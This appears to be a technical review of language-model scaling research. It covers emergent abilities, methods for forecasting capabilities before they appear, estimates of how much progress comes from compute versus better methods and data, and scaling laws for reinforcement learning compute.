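Scores on both parts of the test were changing before the fourth model, but the overall score appears flat until then. Wu and Lo found that the overall score starts to rise sharply when the trend on easy questions turns upwards again. A flat stretch followed by a rise, like the one Du found on MMLU, may therefore not mean that the ability was wholly absent before the threshold.

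### A re-analysis of thousands of open models

Most reports of emergence rely on a few families of models. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, instead analysed 1,186 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table that scores models on the same tests with the same software. They fitted a smooth curve relating parameter count to scores on six benchmarks, allowing for differences in average score between network designs, and concluded that abilities do not appear suddenly.

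Sun and Wang published an extended version in 2025, which Berti and colleagues summarise, adding 4,569 models tested on six harder benchmarks. Those are nearly all the models in the leaderboard's second edition, which held 4,576 when it closed in March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Scores stopped improving reliably above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and on some tests they fell.

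The analysis is large, but its mix of models makes it poorly suited to finding thresholds. In the smaller set, 63% of the models were fine-tuned (trained further from an existing model), and over half used the Llama design. Many entries are therefore variants of the same few base models, and the number of independent pretraining runs is far below 1,186. In addition, 39% of the models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters and only about 2% have more than 35 billion, so a fall in scores at the largest sizes could come from a handful of poorly trained models.

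Another problem is that Sun and colleagues plotted scores against parameters, not training compute or loss, and two models with 7 billion parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text. If one family improves abruptly at 3 billion parameters, another at 7 billion and another at 13 billion, a single curve through all of them will rise gradually. Similarly, the average over many runs in Zhao's experiments rises gradually, although individual models either succeed or fail. Sun and colleagues' method also fits smooth curves by design, which tends to make abrupt changes look gradual.

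Even so, one of the six curves starts flat. Sun and colleagues report that MMLU scores did not rise until models reached about 1.3 billion parameters, although they also write that none of the curves has a flat stage. A flat start followed by a rise roughly fits the 2022 definition of emergence, and MMLU is also the benchmark on which Du found a threshold in loss.

The re-analysis is more informative about parameter counts than about emergence. Among open models of mixed origin, no parameter count reliably separates those that have an ability from those that lack it, and a larger model is often no better than a smaller one. Someone choosing an open model therefore needs to consider its test results as well as its size. To find out whether an ability appears abruptly with scale, researchers would need to train models of many closely spaced sizes on the same text, with several runs at each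 size.

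## Whether an ability can be predicted before it appears

Before paying for a larger model, a developer wants to know whether it will have an ability that current models lack. This is a separate question from whether abilities appear suddenly.

### When every model scores at chance

Once some models beat guessing, a forecaster can fit a curve to their scores and extend it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding results. If every available model is guessing, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use a version of Du's loss threshold in which the score then rises in a straight line:

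score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the threshold, and A sets how fast the score rises once the loss is below E. Suppose three models with losses of 2.5, 2.4 and 2.3 all score 25% on a four-option test. A forecaster can conclude that B is 25% and E is at most 2.3. But E could be 2.29, 1.9 or a loss no model will ever reach, and the forecaster can't estimate A from these scores.

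Switching to a smoother metric does not always make an ability easier to predict. Du still found thresholds after switching, and so did Snell and colleagues, on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Researchers have therefore looked in weaker models for other signs that an ability will appear.

Their evidence varies in strength. With enough adjustable constants, anyone can fit a curve to results that already exist. Fitting the curve only to weak models and then checking it against stronger ones is a harder test. But if the stronger models already exist, researchers can still choose tasks and methods that happen to work, unless they record their predictions before they know the results.

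### Counting very rare successes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use a procedure called PassUntil to measure the rare successes that ordinary tests miss. For each question, they sample answers from the model and check each one, stopping when one or two have passed or after about 100,000 attempts. If r answers pass in K attempts, the estimated chance of success is r/K. For example, a first pass on the 20,000th attempt gives an estimate of 0.005%.

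They then fit a law much like OpenAI's:

pass rate = e^(−c/N^α)

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants for each task. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. One version of the forecast used a single curve for each task. The other used a separate curve for each question, and relied on the loss on the correct answer where small models passed too rarely. The table gives each error as a percentage of the actual pass rate:

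| Task | Actual pass rate | Error with one curve per task | Error with one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 9% too high | 0.05% too low |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 21% too high | 3% too high |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.35% | 9% too high | 2% too high |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.26% | 9% too low | 19% too high |

Hu and colleagues write that they predicted the coding result before the largest model's training started. However, they published the forecast and the result together, and the 0.05% error they emphasise is the smallest of eight. They also did not extrapolate far. Each model had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. The largest model still failed more than 99% of the time at Emoji Movie, a task that involves naming the film a row of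 emoji describes. The study shows that researchers can measure and extrapolate very low success rates, but not that they can predict when a model will become useful.

PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, which hides small improvements. It also fails if a model never answers correctly. On three of eight BIG-bench tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, the smallest models produced no correct answers even in 100,000 attempts.

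On the other five tasks, success rose faster than the law allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They argue that the need for several reasoning steps cannot explain this. If each step follows the law, the hardest step increasingly limits the result, so progress should slow down. They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task. Invented numbers show why this would mislead a forecaster:

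| Model size | Pass rate of circuit A | Pass rate of circuit B | Pass rate of the better circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | almost 0 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 39% | 39% |

Both circuits follow the law, but B improves faster. A researcher who had tested only the two smallest models would see A's progress and forecast 5% for the largest model instead of 39%. Hu and colleagues found that a two-circuit curve matched their results better than the ordinary law, but the curve has twice as many constants, and they fitted it after they had the results. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict such tasks or say whether the circuits exist.

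### Bringing the threshold forward by finetuning

When Snell and colleagues finetuned models on examples of a single task, the models started to beat guessing at a higher loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. More finetuning examples move the threshold further towards weaker models. Their forecast uses this pattern:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model that cannot yet do the task from a few examples in its prompt.
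2. Finetune each checkpoint on several different amounts of task data.
3. Estimate how the threshold E depends on the number of examples D, using the formula E = k × (ln D)^a + C, where k, a and C are fitted constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, fitting the curve to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and checking it against those with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in loss. They then removed the later small checkpoints to find out how early the method would have worked:

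| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

None of these reaches a ten-fold increase. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 covered a thousand-fold increase, but it used problems that small models could sometimes solve. Counting any error below 0.1 as a success is also generous. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, 0.1 is roughly the difference in loss between a model with 3 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, each trained on a trillion tokens, and the larger model takes four times as much compute to train. Many of the predictions had much smaller errors, but on GSM8K one failed between two that succeeded.

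The larger OpenLLaMA models already existed, so these were tests on known results. Snell and colleagues had also chosen benchmarks on which those models succeed. The tests therefore can't measure how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

Snell and colleagues made one real forecast, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of them. After finetuning all three, they predicted that the ability would appear once the loss fell about 0.15 below that of the largest model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because that would require a larger model trained on the same text.

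The method also needs suitable training examples, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. It may work less well for tasks that combine many skills. The researchers don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the model or only bring out an ability the model already has.

Even a forecast a few times ahead can save money. The second version of OpenLLaMA used different training text and passed the MMLU threshold at a higher loss on a shared test text than the first. The method correctly predicted this from the small models alone, so a developer could use it to compare training texts without training a large model on each.

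### Inferring one ability from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied existing models instead of training their own. A single model family usually has only three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a steep curve, so they collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. They then looked for a few common factors behind the scores. One factor, close to an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Two more, which gave extra weight to reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

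Within a family, the main factor rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, but the researchers assume that the factors relate to any further task in the same way for every family:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three factors, and the weights w and the constant b are fitted for each task. Ruan and colleagues tested this on tasks from the 2022 survey of emergent abilities, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For all tasks except arithmetic, they fitted the curve only to models trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. With so many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the fits predicted the performance of stronger models much better than training compute alone did.

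They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well for the emergent tasks but were somewhat off for GSM8K with ordinary prompting. This check is stronger evidence than a test on known results, because the researchers could not adjust the formulas to suit models that had not yet come out.

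But the formula predicts an ability from the new model's scores on other benchmarks, which nobody has until the model exists. To use it to plan a training run, a developer would first have to forecast the factors from the planned amount of compute, which adds another source of error. When Ruan and colleagues extrapolated from compute within a single model family, their predictions were accurate on only one of two tasks for each of the two families they tested.

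The method also needs a few models that already do slightly better than chance. When there are very few, as on the Persian questions, the range of possible outcomes can be wide. The method works less well for a skill that the other benchmarks don't cover. The researchers suspect this is why their forecast only roughly matched the results for phonetic transcription, the task on which Wei had pointed to a kink in the loss.

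### Agents and newer forecasting methods

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task, for example by using software. Ruan and colleagues applied their method to two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They set aside the top tenth of the models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and accurately predicted their scores from those of weaker models. Programming ability was an important predictor on both. When they set aside a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low. This was again a test on results that already existed, and it included only two strong models.

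More recent methods predict scores more precisely but have not solved the problem of predicting an ability that no model yet shows. Zhang and colleagues checked their curves of attainable scores against newer models, but only within the range of compute that the older models had covered, so their results do not show whether the curves hold for larger training runs.

The neural network that Hu, Pan and colleagues trained in 2026 also gives a range of likely scores. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they are fairly reliable. The network can make predictions for tasks that were not in its own training data, but it cannot forecast a training run that has not begun.

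Berti and colleagues describe another approach, proposed in 2024, in which researchers test small models on simpler tasks whose results correlate with the later ability. Its developers found emergent abilities harder to predict than other abilities, but not impossible to predict.

### Which abilities come with a given loss

When OpenAI published the loss of its models in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the remark alongside OpenAI's chart. Pachocki partly concedes the point in his own post, which lists "detachment from actionable evaluations" among the weaknesses of loss as a measure, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing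 proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

Yudkowsky's claim is too strong if taken literally. GPT-4 is on the chart, and OpenAI had predicted its loss and its results on most HumanEval problems before training ended. The APPS forecast also specifies an ability and the loss at which it should appear, although for a different family of models.

The best general reply is that loss predicts how capable a model will be overall, even if it does not predict each ability. Kaplan, who was not answering Yudkowsky, wrote in December 2026 that developers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Ruan's results help explain why such a forecast is useful. If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a model that is stronger overall will probably be better at most of what benchmarks test.

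This reply does not help a developer who needs to know about one particular ability, such as finding security flaws in software. Models with the same loss can also have different abilities. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He attributes most of the progress between them to training after pretraining. Someone who correctly listed in 2023 everything a model with GPT-4's loss could do would still have badly underestimated GPT-5.2.

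## How much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods and data

Developers have usually trained each new model with more compute than the last, and each has usually been better. But they also chose better training text, adjusted the network's design and added more training after pretraining, so this pattern does not show that compute caused the improvement. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers would have to train a model using old methods and data with a new compute budget, or new methods and data with an old one. That would be extremely expensive at the scale of frontier models, so most researchers compare existing models and try to separate the causes statistically.

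### Effective compute

Researchers express improvements in methods and data in the same unit as compute. If new methods reach a given level of performance with a third of the compute that the old ones needed, they are three times as efficient. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

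Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁴ FLOP and, a year later, another with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and methods that are three times as efficient. The second model's effective compute is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it should perform about as well as a model trained with that much compute and the first year's methods. Someone who saw only the raw compute would credit the whole improvement to the tripling of compute and expect too much from the next tripling.

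The efficiency gain is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually estimate how much of an improvement compute would explain and attribute the rest to methods and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. If researchers underestimate the effect of compute, they will overestimate the effect of methods and data.

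### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the six-fold estimate

Such an estimate needs a measure of capability that works across several years. Single benchmarks rarely last that long, because a test that separates this year's models is too hard for earlier ones and soon too easy for later ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method but rescales the numbers.

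The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers start with only 1,324 scores from 179 models. A fitting program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula reproduces the scores as closely as possible. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the researchers fix the scale by setting the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. They can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks.

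On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula would give GPT-4 a score of 31% and GPT-5 79%. A single number can't show how a model's performance varies across types of task. Several of Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, do better on a coding benchmark than their capability predicts and worse on one that uses images.

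To estimate the gain in efficiency, Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the effect of compute, and b reflects the quality of a model's methods and data. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Find k from families of models that share the same methods and data but differ in compute. Three families of Llama models give an average of 0.168.
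2. Use this k to calculate b for the most capable models of each period, leaving out those known to have learned from a larger model's outputs. Their b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Work out how much extra compute would have produced the same rise. The answer is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much.

By this estimate, ten times the compute raises capability by 0.39, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Frontier models' capability rose by about 0.55 a year overall, so better methods and data would account for slightly more than half of the progress.

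The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only four models in each family:

| Family used to find k | k | Rise in capability from ten times the compute | Yearly gain in efficiency (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 5 times (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 4 times (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 20 times (7–50) |

The less compute seems to help within a model family, the more of the historical improvement the method attributes to everything else. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figures but had no strong reason to exclude them. They also assumed that k stays the same as methods improve, which would make the efficiency gain equal at every scale. They did not have enough data to test this assumption.

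### Why the estimates range so widely

A 2026 review from Epoch AI collects the published estimates. Its author's best guess is that efficiency improves about 10 times a year when all stages of training count, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5 times a year. Combining the two shows how little the range settles:

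| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share due to compute (on a logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 70% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 41% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 29% |

One reason for the wide range is a lack of data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and few models reach the same level of capability at different dates. A simple method is to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given level falls, but with so few models the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve about 244 million times (5¹²) in a year.

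Developers also choose how much data and compute to use, partly based on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this can distort the estimates. If companies with better methods use less data because they can beat their rivals without it, data will look less useful than it is, and the estimate of progress over time will be too high. If those companies use more data, the estimate will be too low. In simulations with a true gain of 45% a year, moderate bias produced an estimate of 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

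Whitfill's main example is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper also led by Ho, which estimated a gain of about three-fold a year. The exponent for data in that analysis was about 0.04, whereas controlled experiments, including the Chinchilla refit, give about 0.37. Because the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, Whitfill calculates that the paper may overstate the rate about nine-fold. Correcting for this would reduce the yearly gain from three-fold to about 13%. This is a first-pass calculation, and Whitfill acknowledges that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

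Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, causes a different problem. Epoch AI's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for an existing capability without helping anyone to reach a new one.

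*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) distinguishes between building better models and building models that need less compute. It analysed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimating the effects of compute, release date and developer together. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but the compute that major developers needed for a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

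The 80–90% estimate is well above Ho's estimate that compute accounts for less than half of frontier progress. The two studies differ more over how fast compute grew than over how fast efficiency improved. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold over about 20 months, or three- to four-fold a year. Meanwhile, the compute of the top-scoring models in their data grew almost 5,000-fold. At five-fold a year, it would have grown only about 14-fold. The growth in their data is so large partly because their best early model is Llama 2, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4. The 80–90% estimate is therefore a poor guide to compute's contribution at companies that were ahead from the start.

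### Gains in efficiency that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that gains in efficiency depend on the amount of compute, whereas all the estimates above treat the two as separate causes. They trained their own models rather than comparing published ones, and measured how much compute transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one token after another) needed to reach the same loss. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

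The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because its loss falls faster. The reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) for transformers and as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each ten-fold increase in C.

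A single invention can look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, describes a hypothetical case in which developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. Each year's models would be further ahead of what an LSTM could have achieved with the same compute, so the usual method would show continuing algorithmic progress even though the algorithms had not changed since 2018.

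Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2025, methods were 21,400 times more efficient than LSTMs at the compute of frontier models. On a logarithmic scale, 91% of this gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the switch to transformers and the move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's recipe for splitting compute between model size and data. In the team's experiments, four later refinements to the transformer together improved efficiency by only about a third, and this varied little with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the total gain would have been only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

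These totals are extrapolated from much smaller training runs. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. No run used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷, while the totals for 2025 apply to runs of about 10²³. A small error in the exponents therefore has a large effect. For 2023, the paper's main analysis gives a total of 6,930 times and its sensitivity analysis gives 3,360 times. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can lower the second figure to 485 or raise it to 35,860. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least within the range tested, but weak evidence of its size in a frontier model. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap.

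The list of methods whose gains depend on scale may also be incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as about two-fold at any scale. Forethought cites two other studies that estimated it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grew with compute.

If much of the progress in efficiency depends on scale, it will slow once compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better methods help only up to a limit set by the available compute. With a fixed amount of compute, capability would then eventually stagnate even if methods kept improving.

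### Better text and better recipes

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not measure the value of better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both methods and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text collection and a published recipe (a network design with its optimiser and training settings). They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the latest came from much larger collections that developers had filtered with trained classifiers.

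Because the models were trained on different texts, Patel and Han compared them by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so using both would make training about 44 times as efficient.

That works out to about 1.9 times a year over six years, far below the estimates of 6 or 10. One likely reason is that the experiment covers only pretraining with public methods and data, which leaves out the later training and private data that companies spend heavily on. It also starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it misses the largest gain that Gundlach's team found. The experiment's small scale may also lower the estimate, if some of the newer recipes help more in larger runs.

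Patel and Han doubt that the balance between data and recipes would be the same for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so every bad page it learns from displaces something more useful. A large model has room to learn from poor text too, and strict filtering might leave it so little text that it has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought mentions research in which filtering helped at small compute budgets but made results worse once there was enough compute.

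The figure of 3.7 times probably also understates the value of better recipes. Much research on network design aims to make large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or reducing memory use. A change that prevents a 10²⁵ FLOP run from failing may bring no measurable benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The finding that data matters a great deal fits other evidence, including the comparison of training texts in *LLMs on the Line*. According to the 2024 paper on algorithmic progress, its estimate combines improvements in algorithms and data. The usual name for these gains, "algorithmic progress", is therefore misleading, as Epoch AI concludes in its review.

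### How compute feeds the search for better methods

Compute may also contribute indirectly, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases a forecast on this link. It measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

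They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that better methods come from experiments, which also require compute. Each further gain in efficiency may be harder to find than the last. If the compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, progress in efficiency then settles at a proportional rate:

growth in efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute

Both growth rates are logarithmic. The constant λ measures how much research speeds up with extra compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

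Suppose that λ/β is 1, close to an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, and that a company's compute for both training and experiments grows four-fold a year. Efficiency then also grows four-fold a year, and effective compute grows 16-fold. If compute growth slows to two-fold a year, efficiency growth eventually slows to two-fold as well, and effective compute grows only four-fold. A forecaster who assumed efficiency would still grow four-fold would expect effective compute to grow eight-fold. The slowdown halves the growth of effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

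Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the existing trend continued. They would reach 80% seven years later than on that trend. The researchers present these dates mainly as an illustration.

The theory predicts that the time horizon should rise as a power law in training compute, with the same exponent whatever methods a developer uses. This was roughly true in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, although the gains seemed to level off among the largest models. The researchers acknowledge that two families are not much evidence. If the levelling off is real, a slowdown in compute would cause longer delays than they forecast.

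The conclusion depends most on the assumption that compute is what limits research. When Whitfill and colleagues also accounted for the number of researchers, halving the growth in compute slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But their model assumes that AI systems will not take over the research and quickly find better methods without more compute.

Epoch AI's review notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains. Both observations are hard to reconcile with a simple theory that compute drives progress. But companies may have kept increasing the compute they use for experiments while their largest training runs grew slowly. In that case, compute could still have driven the progress, but anyone comparing only training runs would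 attribute it to better methods.

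## What more compute buys in reinforcement learning

Much of the compute developers have added since 2024 has gone into reinforcement learning (RL). The scaling laws for pretraining do not apply to RL, because the model learns from a different kind of signal.

Pretraining measures the model's error on every token, but in RL a model may write thousands of tokens and get a single score for all of them. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) let a model write up to about 14,000 tokens on a mathematics problem, then gave it +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one.

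The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, scoring 1 for a right attempt and −1 for a wrong one, and the training program compares each score with the average for that problem. If 4 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so a right attempt is 1.5 above average and a wrong one is 0.5 below. The program then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts are right or all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

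Researchers usually measure progress in RL by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and in practice it levels off well below that, so a scaling law for RL has to include an upper limit.

### The S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues use this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount of RL compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The formula describes one model learning from one set of problems.

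The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the researchers regularly tested it on 1,000 similar problems it had not trained on. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the results from the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest and put the ceiling on the model's score at 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 100%, or at 74% when the researchers left out more of the early results.

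This forecast predicted the second half of a run from the first, a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which spanned a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But the estimated ceiling was stable. Fitting the whole run moved it by only one point, and when the team repeated a smaller run three times, the ceilings differed by little more than that.

The largest run had a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70. These values show how differently two ten-fold increases can turn out:

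| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the total gain made so far | Added by the last ten-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7% | |
| 10,000 | 46% | 45 points |
| 100,000 | 98% | 51 points |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 2 points |

Below the midpoint, going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours takes the model from almost none of its total gain to nearly half. Near the ceiling, going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours would raise the pass rate by at most 1.4 percentage points, even if the model's pass rate had started at zero. The last row is an extrapolation well beyond the data.

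Once this run is near its ceiling, ten times the compute closes about 98% of the remaining gap, whereas in pretraining it removes only about a third of the reducible loss. RL on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems therefore soon stops producing large gains, and the most important question for a developer is whether the ceiling can be raised.

### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

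Several changes did raise it:

| Set-up | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61% | 2,542 |
| Longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71% | 4,242 |

Longer attempts and larger batches raise the performance a model can eventually reach, but they slow its improvement at first. At 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe has made 93% of its eventual gain and the large-batch version only 46%, so a developer who compared them at that point would choose the one that ends up worse. The larger model did not have this slow start, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. All of these comparisons leave out pretraining compute.

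The program that writes the attempts and the one that learns from them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which can disrupt training. Calculating the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. Replacing a popular formula for updating the model with either of two newer ones also raised it. Other choices mainly affected speed, including how the program rescales the scores and how many attempts it makes per problem when the total batch size stays the same.

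This division is less firm than it sounds. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in their finished recipe, every version reached nearly the same ceiling, including those without the extra precision or the newer update formula. A flaw that lowers the ceiling of a weak recipe may do little harm in a strong one. The paper also gives two accounts of a method that lets the model keep writing attempts while it trains. According to the main text, the method mostly improves speed, but according to the appendix, it raises the ceiling.

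The curve also applies only while training remains stable. A recipe modelled on one from DeepSeek broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing number of attempts hit the length limit before finishing. Gains on one kind of problem may not carry over to others. With small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

### How far ahead an RL forecast can reach

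Researchers do not yet agree that an S-shaped curve is the right law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the levelling-off usually comes so late that most developers run out of compute first. Several research groups therefore use a simpler law, in which the pass rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + b × log(C/C₀)

Here b and C₀ are constants fitted to the data. Both laws fitted the paper's results almost perfectly. Their forecasts for mathematics and average scores were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable because training is noisier there.

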